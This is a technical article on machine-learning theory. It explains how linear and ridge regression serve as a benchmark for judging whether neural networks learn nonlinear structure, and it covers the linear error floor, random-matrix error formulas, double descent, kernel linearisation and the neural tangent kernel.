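# Linear Regression as a Benchmark for What Neural Networks Learn

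## The question: does a network learn more than a linear function?

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input variables. Neural networks can represent far more complicated functions, and people use them because they expect them to find patterns a weighted sum would miss. But a network can have a low error on new data without finding such patterns. If the quantity to predict rises fairly steadily with some combination of the inputs, a linear model will also predict it well, and a network with the same error may have learned only a weighted sum. Theorists who study what networks learn therefore compare them with linear regression, whose error they can calculate exactly when there are many examples and many input variables.

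### Networks and linear fits

The data consist of n examples. Each example pairs a list x of d input variables with a label y, the number to predict. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work mainly with the two-layer network, which in its plainest form is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … , a sum over N hidden units.

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs and applies a fixed activation function σ to it. The first layer has weights w and the second has weights a, for a total of N(d + 1) weights. If σ were linear, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, so any nonlinearity comes from σ.

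The squared loss on an example is (y − f(x))². The training error is the average of this loss over the n training examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The test error can be much larger than the training error, because a model with enough weights can fit every training label, including the noise, and still predict new examples badly.

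Linear regression looks for the weights b that minimise the training error of the prediction b·x. With fewer examples than inputs the problem has no unique answer, because many different weight vectors fit the data equally well. Ridge regression repairs this with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + λ‖b‖²,

and for any λ above zero this has exactly one solution, b = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, where the rows of X are the examples and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero, which introduces a systematic error but makes the fit less sensitive to noise. As λ shrinks to nothing, the formula picks the smallest of the best-fitting weight vectors, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) note in *Lecture notes*.

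Kernel regression applies the same method to nonlinear features of the input, such as all products of two input variables. The solution depends on the features only through their inner products, so it can be computed from a function k(x, x′), the kernel, that returns the inner product for any two inputs. The features never have to be listed, and there can be infinitely many of them. For this reason, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, treat kernel regression as linear regression in a feature space. Its predictions can be nonlinear in x, but the features are chosen before the labels are seen. A network can also adapt its features to the task by changing its first-layer weights in response to the labels, which researchers call feature learning.

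### Teacher and student

To judge whether a network has learned nonlinear structure, we need to know how much of it the data contains, and for real data nobody knows this. Theorists therefore generate their own data. They choose a function f*, called the teacher, draw inputs at random, and compute the labels as y = f*(x) plus noise. The model trained on these examples is called the student. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces this setup to work on the perceptron, an early single-unit classifier, and formulates linear regression in the same terms.

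Since f* is known, one can measure the student's error against f*(x) instead of the noisy label. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) does this, and the figures below do the same. Test error on noisy labels is larger by the variance of the noise, so anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to check which error each one reports.

A common teacher is the single-index target f*(x) = g(β·x), where β is a unit vector and g is a function of one variable. The label depends on the d inputs only through their projection onto β. The student must learn β, and usually g, from the data.

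### Why examples and inputs grow together

Classical statistics holds the number of inputs d fixed and lets the number of examples n go to infinity. A linear model's estimation error then shrinks toward zero roughly like d/n. This is a reasonable approximation for ten inputs and a million examples, but *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) points out that in genomics, neuroscience and imaging, the number of inputs is often comparable to the number of examples or larger.

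The classical formulas can then fail outright. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) notes that the standard estimate for logistic regression, the linear method for yes-or-no labels, may not exist when the number of features is comparable to the number of observations.

The proportional limit replaces the classical assumption by letting n, d and often the number of hidden units N go to infinity at fixed ratios. If n = 5d, for example, d/n stays at 0.2 however large the problem becomes, so limited data still affects the error even in the limit. Variation between random datasets vanishes, and the test error of ridge regression converges to a number that depends on the ratios, the penalty and the noise.

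The limit of infinitely many inputs is useful only if it also describes problems of ordinary size, and there is good evidence that it does. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) found its formulas for the error rate of a regularised classifier accurate with 500 examples and 500 features. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, reports excellent agreement with performance on practical data.

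Counting coefficients also shows why a linear model is the natural benchmark at this scale. Take d = 1,000 and n = 5,000. A linear function has 1,000 unknown weights, and 5,000 examples are enough to estimate them reasonably well. A general quadratic function has another 500,500 coefficients, about a hundred times the number of examples, and no method can determine them without further assumptions. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, accordingly call the range where n is of the same order as d the linear-model regime. Some nonlinear targets have far fewer unknowns. A single-index target has only the 1,000 entries of β and one curve to estimate, so 5,000 examples might be enough for a student that searches for that structure.

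### The linear and nonlinear parts of a target

Suppose the d inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Any target with finite variance then splits, as Ba and colleagues write it, into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

f*(x) = c₀ + c₁(β·x) + f_NL(x).

Here c₀ is the average of f*(x), and the vector c₁β is the average of x f*(x). The nonlinear remainder f_NL averages zero and is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, but it is not independent of x, which fully determines it. When the input coordinates are correlated, the split works the same way, except that c₁β is the average of x f*(x) multiplied by the inverse of the input covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues use this form.

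Because the pieces are uncorrelated, their squared sizes add up. The variance of the target is c₁² plus the average of f_NL². The error of any linear prediction b₀ + b·x separates in the same way:

error = (c₀ − b₀)² + ‖c₁β − b‖² + average of f_NL(x)².

A linear model with the right weights can bring the first two terms to zero, but the last term does not depend on the weights. This term is the linear error floor, the error of the best linear predictor even with unlimited data. Montanari (2020), in *What is Machine Learning (and what we don’t understand about it)*, writes F₁ for the size of the linear part and F* for the size of the nonlinear part, so the floor is F* squared.

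The target erf(β·x) is a convenient example. The error function erf is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Since β has length one, z = β·x is a standard Gaussian variable, so a problem in d dimensions reduces to averages over the single number z.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the total variance of erf(z) from the fact that, for any z, erf(z) is the average of sign(z + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. So erf(z)² is the average of sign(z + ε₁) times sign(z + ε₂) for two independent draws of the noise. The two noisy copies of z each have variance 3/2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 2/3. The product of the signs of two zero-mean Gaussian variables with correlation r averages (2/π) arcsin r. Since erf(z) averages zero by symmetry, its variance is (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465.

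The coefficient of the linear part, c₁, is the average of z erf(z). Because z is Gaussian, this equals the average slope of erf(z). Helias and colleagues show that the average of erf(z + m) over z is erf(m/√3) for any shift m, so c₁ is the slope of erf(m/√3) at m = 0, which is 2/√(3π) = 0.651. The variance of the linear part is c₁² = 4/(3π) = 0.424. Subtracting this from the total variance of erf(z) gives the linear error floor, 0.040.

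So the straight line 0.651z accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance of a visibly curved target. A network with a test error of 0.05 on this task would explain 89 per cent of the variance but still do worse than that line.

The same formulas apply to steeper and shallower curves, and the floor varies a good deal.

| Target | Total variance | Linear part | Linear error floor | Floor as share of total |
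|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf(z/2) | 0.216 | 0.212 | 0.004 | 2% |
| erf(z) | 0.465 | 0.424 | 0.040 | 9% |
| erf(2z) | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.131 | 19% |
| sign(z) | 1 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 36% |

A linear model can fit a target with little squared error if the target hardly bends over the range where z usually falls, mostly between −2 and 2. A target such as z² − 1, by contrast, has no linear part, so a linear model can do no better than guess the average. Its squared error is then at least the target's full variance, 2. The choice of target therefore limits how much a network can improve on a linear model by learning something nonlinear.

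### Three yardsticks

Papers compare networks with "the linear model" or "the optimum", but these terms can refer to different numbers. When Ba and colleagues write of "the best linear model on the input", they mean the linear error floor. Other comparisons use the error of a linear model fitted to the same n examples as the network. Both differ from the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average test error that any method can reach from those n examples.

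The error of the fitted linear model is the floor plus the error from estimating c₁β from limited data, which depends on n/d, the noise and the penalty. The nonlinear part raises the total in two ways. It makes up the floor, and because it is uncorrelated with the inputs, it also disturbs the fit much as extra label noise would. A network that only matches the linear model's error gives no evidence of having learned anything nonlinear. A network that beats it has used the data better than that fit did, but the improvement may come from a better estimate of the linear part. If β has only ten nonzero entries, for example, a linear method that searches for a few large weights will beat ridge regression, and a network might gain in the same way. A badly chosen penalty can also make the linear model easy to beat, so the comparison means little unless λ is well tuned.

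Getting below the linear error floor is much stronger evidence, because no weighted sum of the inputs can do it with any amount of data. The student's function and the target each split into a linear part and a nonlinear part, and the student's error is the mismatch between the linear parts plus the mismatch between the nonlinear parts. The total can fall below the floor only if the student's nonlinear part correlates positively with the target's, so the student must have learned some of the target's nonlinear structure.

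A student can learn some nonlinear structure and still have a test error above the floor. Suppose a student of erf(z) has learned a nonlinear part exactly half the size of the true one. Its nonlinear error is then a quarter of 0.040, or 0.010. If its linear part adds an error of 0.05, its total error is 0.06, which is above the floor of 0.040. This can easily happen when a student has few examples, and test error alone is not enough to detect the nonlinear structure it has learned.

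The Bayes-optimal error is the error of an ideal student. Nguyen and Barbier describe one that is given the full process that generates the data, including the activation function, the noise level and the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. It averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighting each teacher by how well it fits the n examples, and for squared loss no other prediction has a lower average error. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) describes the same quantity as the minimum error over all possible estimators.

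The name is easily confused with the Bayes risk, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari define as the lowest error any predictor could achieve with unlimited information about the data. In their setting, this is the variance of the label noise, which does not depend on n.

No student can beat the Bayes-optimal error on average. If an experiment seems to, then the calculation is wrong, the student had information the ideal one lacked, or the problem was too small for the limiting formula to apply. The Bayes-optimal error shows how much can be learned from a given dataset. A network that stays at the linear error floor may have missed structure that a better method would have found in the same examples. But if the Bayes-optimal error is above that floor, no training procedure can be expected to get below the floor from that many examples, so the network is not at fault for failing to do so.

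## How well linear regression does when data and dimension grow together

The test error of a fitted linear model is the linear error floor plus the extra error from estimating d weights from n examples. In classical statistics, this extra error is about d/n times the noise variance. In the proportional limit it is larger, and without a penalty it can be infinite. Its exact value in this limit follows from a 1967 theorem about the eigenvalues of large random matrices.

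Suppose for now that the labels follow y = b*·x + e. The true weight vector b* has squared length r², and the noise e is independent of the inputs, with mean zero and variance s². The inputs are isotropic, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance one. Let γ = d/n.

### The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix

The formulas for least squares and ridge regression both contain the sample covariance matrix S = XᵀX/n. Its entry in row j and column k is the average of input j times input k over the training examples. Each eigenvalue of S is the mean squared size of the training inputs along the matching eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is small, the training inputs barely vary in that direction, so the examples carry little information about the weight along it.

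The true covariance matrix of isotropic inputs is the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal one. With d fixed and n growing, S converges to it. In the proportional limit each single entry of S is still accurate, but there are d² entries, and their small errors add up to a lasting spread in the eigenvalues. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the shape of that spread. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, give it as the density

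p(x) = √((x − x₋)(x₊ − x)) / (2πγx), between x₋ = (1 − √γ)² and x₊ = (1 + √γ)².

The eigenvalues of S range from 0.31 to 2.09 when n = 5d, from 0.09 to 2.91 when n = 2d, and from 0 to 4 when n = d. If n is smaller than d, S has rank at most n, so at least a fraction 1 − n/d of its eigenvalues are zero. Independent non-Gaussian inputs with the same mean and variance lead to the same density if they don't have heavy tails.

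The error formulas need only one summary of the density, the average of 1/(x + λ) over all eigenvalues x. Call it m(λ). It solves a quadratic equation, which Liao and Mahoney call the Marchenko-Pastur equation:

γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m = 1.

When λ = 0 and n is larger than d, the solution is m = 1/(1 − γ), so the average of 1/x is 1.25 at n = 5d and 2 at n = 2d, and it grows without limit as n approaches d.

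### Least squares and the peak at n = d

With more examples than inputs, least squares gives b̂ = b* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. The estimate is right on average, and noise causes all of its error. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue x, the noise produces a squared error of s²/(nx) on average. Summing over the d eigenvectors gives the estimation error

E = s² · (d/n) · (average of 1/x) = s²γ/(1 − γ).

The total error, including the floor, is s² + E = s²/(1 − γ). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) traces this formula to earlier work on random matrices and extends the analysis to n smaller than d. In that case, the standard choice is the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that matches every training label. Gradient descent started from zero converges to this fit.

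The minimum-norm fit has two sources of error. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the fitted weights have no component outside that span. A random span of this size misses a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of b*, which costs r²(1 − 1/γ). The noise adds s²/(γ − 1). The estimation error is

E = r²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1) for n < d.

Both formulas go to infinity as n approaches d because the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero there. At that point the fit has just enough freedom to match every training label, including the noise, and doing so requires enormous weights in the directions where the inputs hardly vary. With fewer examples than dimensions, many fits are exact, and the one with the smallest norm has moderate weights again. If r² is larger than s², the error first falls as the number of examples grows, then rises to a peak at n = d and falls again, a pattern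 called double descent.

Training error does not reveal the peak in estimation error. In *Large deviations for linear regressions*, Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2026) show that the typical training error is s²(1 − γ) per example, so it shrinks to zero exactly where the estimation error diverges. They also calculate how far a single dataset's training error is likely to stray from the typical value. With 300 inputs and 400 examples, the chance that the training error is half its typical size is less than 1 in 15,000.

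### Ridge regression with the best penalty

A penalty removes the peak. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue x, ridge regression shrinks the true weight by the factor x/(x + λ), which introduces a systematic error, and it damps the noise as well. The squared length of b* spreads evenly over the eigenvectors on average, so the estimation error is

E = average over x of (λ²r² + γs²x) / (x + λ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = γs²/r². The eigenvalue x has dropped out, so one penalty is best for every direction at once. At that penalty the fraction simplifies and E = γs²m(λ). Substituting this into the Marchenko-Pastur equation gives a quadratic equation for E, which rearranges to

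E = 1 / (1/r² + (n/d)/(s² + E)).

With no data, E equals r², the error of predicting zero. Each example adds information about a given weight, but the noise s² and the remaining error E in all the other weights make that information less precise. This is why E appears on both sides of the equation.

Dobriban and Wager proved the corresponding theorem for ridge regression in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*. The theorem assumes random true weights with mean zero and equal variances, and it covers any input covariance with bounded eigenvalues. Their closed formula agrees with the equation above when the inputs are isotropic. They found it accurate in simulations with as few as 16 inputs.

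If the weights and the noise are Gaussian, no method has a lower average error than ridge regression with this penalty. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an equation for the Bayes-optimal error of a linear target whose weights have unequal variances, and with equal variances it reduces to the equation for E. The penalty depends on r² and s², which are unknown for real data, but Hastie and colleagues show that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that is just as good in the limit. This method fits the model with one example left out, tests it on that example, and repeats for every example.

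### Why the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise

The derivation assumed that e does not depend on the inputs. For a nonlinear target without label noise, e is the nonlinear part f_NL(x), which the inputs determine completely. The formulas still hold, and the reason is easiest to see for a single-index target with Gaussian inputs.

For such a target, f_NL(x) depends on x only through β·x. Because the inputs are Gaussian, their components in the d − 1 directions orthogonal to β are independent of β·x, so f_NL(x) acts as independent noise for the weights in those directions. Along β, f_NL(x) is uncorrelated with the input but not independent of it. This affects only one weight out of d, and the error in that weight vanishes in the limit. The estimation error is therefore the same as if the target were linear with added random noise whose variance equals the linear error floor.

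The same replacement works with penalties other than ridge. *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements* (2015) covers labels that are a nonlinear function of one projection of the input, with a family of penalties that favour simple weight vectors, such as those with few nonzero entries.

If the labels also contain random noise, its variance adds to the floor, and s² in the formulas for E is their sum. The nonlinear part acts as noise only for a linear model. A student with the right nonlinear features can predict it from x, which is how a network can improve on linear regression.

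### The erf target

The target erf(β·x) has r² = 0.424 and, without label noise, s² = 0.040. The total errors, s² + E, are as follows.

| Examples | Least squares or minimum-norm fit | Best ridge fit | Best penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = d/2 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.189 |
| n = d | infinite | 0.152 | 0.095 |
| n = 2d | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| n = 5d | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| n = 10d | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

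The least-squares entries need one division each. At n = 2d the error is 0.040/(1 − 0.5) = 0.080, and at n = 5d it is 0.040/0.8 = 0.050. The ridge entries come from the quadratic form of the equation for E,

E² + (s² + (n/d − 1)r²)E = r²s².

At n = d the bracket equals s², and the solution is E = 0.112, so the total is 0.152. E falls to 0.034 at n = 2d and 0.010 at n = 5d.

These labels contain no randomness, yet the fit without a penalty still has the full peak. As n grows, its error falls to 0.261 at about n = 0.69d, climbs to infinity, and returns to 0.261 only at about n = 1.18d. When n is between 0.91d and 1.09d, the fit is worse than predicting zero for every input, which has an error of 0.465. A network that beats unpenalised least squares in this range may do so only because it avoids the peak.

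At n = d, the ridge fit's error is 0.152, which is 0.112 above the floor. A network could reach 0.05 there just by estimating the linear part better, without learning any of the target's curvature. At n = 10d, ridge is only 0.004 above the floor, so a network that clearly beats ridge is also below the floor. Experiments with many examples per input dimension are therefore much easier to interpret than experiments near n = d.

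The gap is larger for a sharper target such as sign(β·x). The lowest error any linear model can reach on this target is 0.363. At n = 5d, least squares has an error of 0.454 and the best ridge fit has an error of 0.441.

### What correlated inputs change

Real inputs are usually correlated, so their true covariance matrix Σ is not the identity. This does not change the error of least squares when n is larger than d, because correlated inputs are a linear transformation of uncorrelated ones, and least squares makes the same predictions before and after any invertible linear transformation. Hastie and colleagues give the error as s²γ/(1 − γ) for every Σ whose eigenvalues stay away from zero.

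The minimum-norm fit and ridge regression do depend on Σ, because both favor short weight vectors, and rescaling the inputs changes the length of the weight vector that gives the same predictions. Their error depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and on how the true weights line up with its eigenvectors. Hastie and colleagues reduce the error of the minimum-norm fit to a single equation that a computer can solve quickly. If the true weights have no preferred direction, the error behaves much as it does for isotropic inputs.

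Hastie and colleagues work out an example in which the weights point along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Each input is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, and the target depends on those variables. For natural settings, the error of the minimum-norm fit keeps falling as inputs are added beyond n, and the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are many more inputs than examples. With isotropic inputs, by contrast, a penalty always helps if there is any noise.

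When inputs are correlated, ridge regression can predict well even if its weights are inaccurate. In units where the noise variance is one, Dobriban and Wager found that the total prediction error of the best ridge fit times the squared error of its weights equals r² at n = d, for any input covariance. Strong correlation makes prediction easy because the labels vary along only a few input directions, but it makes the individual weights hard to estimate. For the erf target with isotropic inputs, the prediction error at n = d is 3.79 and the weight error is 2.79, in units of s². Their product is 10.57, which equals r²/s², consistent with this relation.

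*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* explains that how much Σ affects the error also depends on the strength of the signal. When n is larger than d and the noise is very weak, the best ridge fit does no better than least squares, so Σ has almost no influence. When n is smaller than d, the error grows in proportion to r², with a constant that depends on all the eigenvalues of Σ. A benchmark on correlated data with few examples therefore needs the ridge error under the actual covariance rather than the isotropic formulas.

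### Linear networks that beat ridge regression

A network without an activation function can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so its test error never falls below the lowest error a linear function can reach. Some of these networks still beat the best ridge fit, so beating ridge does not prove that a network has learned anything nonlinear.

The simplest example is the diagonal linear network, f(x) = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂ + … , in which each input has its own hidden unit. It computes a linear function with weights θᵢ = aᵢwᵢ. Practitioners usually train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all weights, here λ times the sum of aᵢ² + wᵢ². For a given product θᵢ, this penalty is smallest when aᵢ and wᵢ are equal in size, and it then equals 2λ|θᵢ|. Linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the LASSO, and Defilippis and colleagues use this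 equivalence to calculate the network's error.

Ridge regression shrinks all weights in proportion, while the LASSO moves each noisy estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to exactly zero if it is smaller than that amount. This removes most of the noise in weights that are really zero or nearly so, while shrinking large weights only a little.

For the erf target, suppose that n = d and only 5 per cent of the entries of β are nonzero, with Gaussian values. With r² = 0.424 and s² = 0.040, the equations of Defilippis and colleagues give the diagonal network an error of about 0.050 at its best penalty. The best ridge fit has an error of 0.152, since its error depends only on the length of the weight vector, and it would need about five times as many examples to reach 0.050. The diagonal network reaches this lower error without learning any of the curve in the erf function.

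Defilippis and colleagues mainly study targets whose weights decay, with the i-th weight typically proportional in size to i^(−κ) for κ above 1/2. With noisy labels and the best penalty, the network's estimation error falls as n^(−1 + 1/(2κ)), up to logarithmic factors, from small n until n reaches d^(2κ). For κ = 1, four times the data halves the error. The Bayes-optimal error falls at the same rate. Ridge regression on isotropic inputs recovers at most a fraction n/d of the linear part, so it recovers very little when n is much smaller than d.

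These rates are partly extrapolated, because the underlying equations are proven only when n/d and the penalty stay fixed, and Defilippis and colleagues assume that they hold outside that range. Their simulations, with 100 to 800 inputs, closely match the predictions. The gain requires weights concentrated on a few inputs. If all the weights are Gaussian with equal variance, tuned ridge regression is already the best linear method, and the diagonal network cannot beat it. If the penalty is too weak, the network also fits the noise, and its error peaks at n = d, as it does for least squares.

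A deep linear network multiplies the input by several full weight matrices in turn. Like linear regression, it can only compute a linear function, but its training is nonlinear and its internal features change in response to the labels. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) analyses the effect of one gradient descent step on very wide deep linear networks. Such a step improves the features of some nonlinear networks, so the linear case is a useful control.

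Before the step, the similarity between two examples in any hidden layer is just the inner product of their inputs, divided by d. The training examples thus have a kernel matrix K = XXᵀ/d. After a step of size η, the kernel matrix in layer ℓ is

K + (η²/n²) · (1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) · K y yᵀ K.

The new term makes examples more similar if their inputs relate to the labels in the same way, and it is stronger in deeper layers. This is feature learning, but it changes predictions only modestly. Kernel regression on the new features gives exactly the old ridge prediction multiplied by a constant c ≥ 1 that is the same for every input x. Ridge regression shrinks the predictions, and the training step scales them up again. In the proportional limit, c differs from 1 only if the ridge penalty is nonzero and η²ℓ³ is as large as d, through either a large step or a deep layer.

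Rescaling can help when one direction of the inputs carries much more variance than the rest and the target depends on it. Bhandarkar and Hanin study inputs with variance 1 + g along one direction and 1 along all others, and fewer examples than inputs. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true weights, which have length one, let s² be the noise variance and write q = n/d. A network after one step, with a suitable penalty, has a lower error than every ridge fit whenever

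(1 + gq)² / (g(1 + g)(1 − q)²) < ρ²/s² < (1 + gq)³ / (g(1 + g)(1 − q)³).

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For g = 10 and n = d/2, the range runs from 1.3 to 15.7. With ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.25, the ratio ρ²/s² is 1.44, just inside the range. The error formulas of Bhandarkar and Hanin give a lowest estimation error of about 0.51 after the step, about 5 per cent below the 0.54 of the best ridge fit. The best fit after the step uses a heavier penalty, which suppresses noise in the weak directions, and the factor c offsets part of the resulting shrinkage in the strong direction.

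Further training does not remove the dependence on the inputs. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, also study inputs with one strong direction, but train two-layer linear networks to the end, starting from very small weights. The weights first grow along the direction in which inputs and labels are most correlated, and only later adjust towards the true weights. The final test error is lower when the strong direction lines up with the target.

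Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the one-step gain disappears if the inputs are isotropic or the strong direction is orthogonal to the true weights, so that no combination of penalty and step size beats the best ridge fit. The formula for the ridge error explains the isotropic case. The best penalty already shrinks the estimate by the right amount along every eigenvector, so multiplying all predictions by a number above 1 can only make them worse.

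## Networks whose first layer is not trained

If a network's first layer keeps its random starting weights or barely changes them, training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features. In the proportional limit, this does no better than well-tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs. The activation function affects the result only by adding noise to the features and a penalty on the weights.

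### Why kernel matrices become linear

The argument is simplest for kernel regression, which describes such a network when it has infinitely many hidden units. For a new input x, kernel regression predicts

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y.

Here K is the n × n kernel matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the vector k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and δ ≥ 0 is the penalty. Suppose the inputs are isotropic and the kernel depends only on their inner product, so that k(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d) for some smooth function h.

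Two independent inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. For d = 1,000, x·x′/d is typically about 0.03 in size for independent inputs and close to 1 for an input paired with itself. The kernel matrix K therefore depends only on the behavior of h near 0 and near 1. *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) used this to show that K is essentially linear when n and d are comparable.

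Away from the diagonal, t = x·x′/d is small, so we can expand h(t) = h(0) + h′(0)t + h″(0)t²/2 + … and ask what each term adds to the matrix. The constant h(0) gives a matrix with the same number everywhere. The linear term gives h′(0)XXᵀ/d. Its entries are small, but they follow a consistent pattern across the matrix, so its eigenvalues do not shrink as d grows. The quadratic term has an average of h″(0)/(2d), which slightly shifts the constant. What remains of it fluctuates from pair to pair with a size of about 1/d, and an n × n matrix of such fluctuations has eigenvalues of at most about √n/d, which vanish. Higher terms are smaller still. On the diagonal the true value is h(1), and the expansion has supplied only h(0) + h′(0), so the difference has to be added back:

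K ≈ D·I + h(0)·11ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d, with D = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0),

where 1 is a column of ones.

Substituting this into the prediction formula gives a ridge regression with an intercept. In the notation used for ridge regression so far, its penalty is

λ = (d/n)·(D + δ)/h′(0).

The nonlinear part of the kernel affects the fit only through D, which adds to the penalty. The kernel h(t) = eᵗ has D = e − 2 = 0.718. With n = 2d and no explicit penalty, λ is 0.359, while the best penalty for the target erf(β·x) is 0.047. The kernel fit has an error of 0.116, compared with 0.074 for the best ridge fit, and raising δ only increases the error. The flatter kernel h(t) = e^(0.18t) gives almost exactly the best penalty and matches the best ridge fit. The width of the kernel only sets a ridge penalty here, although practitioners usually think of it as controlling how wiggly the fitted function can be.

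El Karoui also treated kernels that depend on the distance between inputs, such as the Gaussian kernel. He noted that the result conflicts with the usual reasons for using kernels, which come from problems with few input variables. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) later relaxed his smoothness conditions, proving similar approximations for a large class of input distributions while requiring h to be differentiable only at 0.

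### Predictions, training and optimality

In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) extended El Karoui's theorems about the kernel matrix to a wider class of kernels and worked out what the theorems imply for learning. They assume that each input is x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than five finite moments. The covariance Σ must be positive definite with bounded eigenvalues, and n must grow in proportion to d. The kernel can be any smooth function of the two inputs' squared lengths and their inner product.

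Under these assumptions, kernel regression and a ridge regression with matching penalties make the same prediction at a random new input, up to a difference that vanishes in the limit. The two fits differ at the training inputs. With δ = 0, the kernel fit passes through every training label because K is invertible, while the equivalent ridge fit has a positive penalty and misses them. The predictions still agree at new inputs because the kernel fit reaches the training labels through a narrow spike at each training input, and new inputs almost never land near one.

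The equivalence also holds during training. If gradient descent starts from zero on both models, and the linear model's inputs and intercept are rescaled suitably, their predictions agree after every step. Stopping early therefore does not help the kernel model capture nonlinear structure that its final fit misses.

The remaining theorem of Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues assumes that the target is a random function drawn from the Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel. The target's values at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by k. In this case, kernel regression with δ equal to the noise variance is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no method does better on average. A linear model matches it, so the linear model is Bayes-optimal too.

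This is surprising because such a target can be far from linear. One of their experiments uses the kernel h(t) = (t + 0.1)² with 2,000 input dimensions. The constant contributes 0.01 to h(1) = 1.21, the linear part 0.2 and the quadratic part 1.0, so a linear function can explain only about a sixth of the target's variance. Still, the linear fit and the kernel fit had almost the same error, close to the theoretical optimum. The quadratic part has about two million random coefficients, far more than a few thousand examples can determine, so the Bayes-optimal error is above the lowest error a linear function can reach.

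The theorem does not cover a target with fewer unknowns, such as a teacher network with a fixed number of hidden units. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues point out that such a teacher is not a Gaussian process, and that earlier studies found nonlinear students performed much better than linear ones on these teachers.

### The neural tangent kernel

Training the first layer does not always take a network out of this regime. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, expand the two-layer network around its starting weights, written here with a superscript zero:

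f(x) ≈ f⁰(x) + Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) σ(wᵢ⁰·x) + Σ aᵢ⁰ σ′(wᵢ⁰·x) (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)·x.

The right-hand side is nonlinear in x but linear in the changes to the weights. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute that each has to move only a little for the network to fit the labels. With the usual scaling, the expansion stays accurate throughout training, and training the network is a kernel regression whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

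Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler first described this regime and named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The kernel of a finite network is random because the starting weights are random, but they proved that it converges to a fixed function as the hidden layers widen. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) describes both this result and their other theorem, that the kernel keeps the same limit during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the second result holds up to a bounded training time.

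For the two-layer network, training the second layer alone gives a kernel equal to the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over the random weights. Training the first layer alone gives x·x′/d times the average of σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′). Both kernels depend only on the inputs' lengths and inner product. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth that starts from Gaussian weights has the same property, so the theorems of Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues apply to such networks.

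To find the equivalent ridge penalty, split the activation function as we split targets earlier:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + σ_NL(z),

and let ν² be the average of σ_NL(z)² for standard Gaussian z. If only the second layer is trained and the weight vectors have length one, h′(0) = μ₁² and D = ν². For σ = erf these are 0.424 and 0.040, the linear part and floor of the erf target. The penalty of the network is then (d/n)·0.040/0.424, which is exactly the best ridge penalty for that target. An infinitely wide random network with the same activation function as its teacher, and no explicit penalty, therefore has the same error as the best ridge fit for any ratio of n to d. Sharing the teacher's activation function has given it a well-chosen penalty and nothing else.

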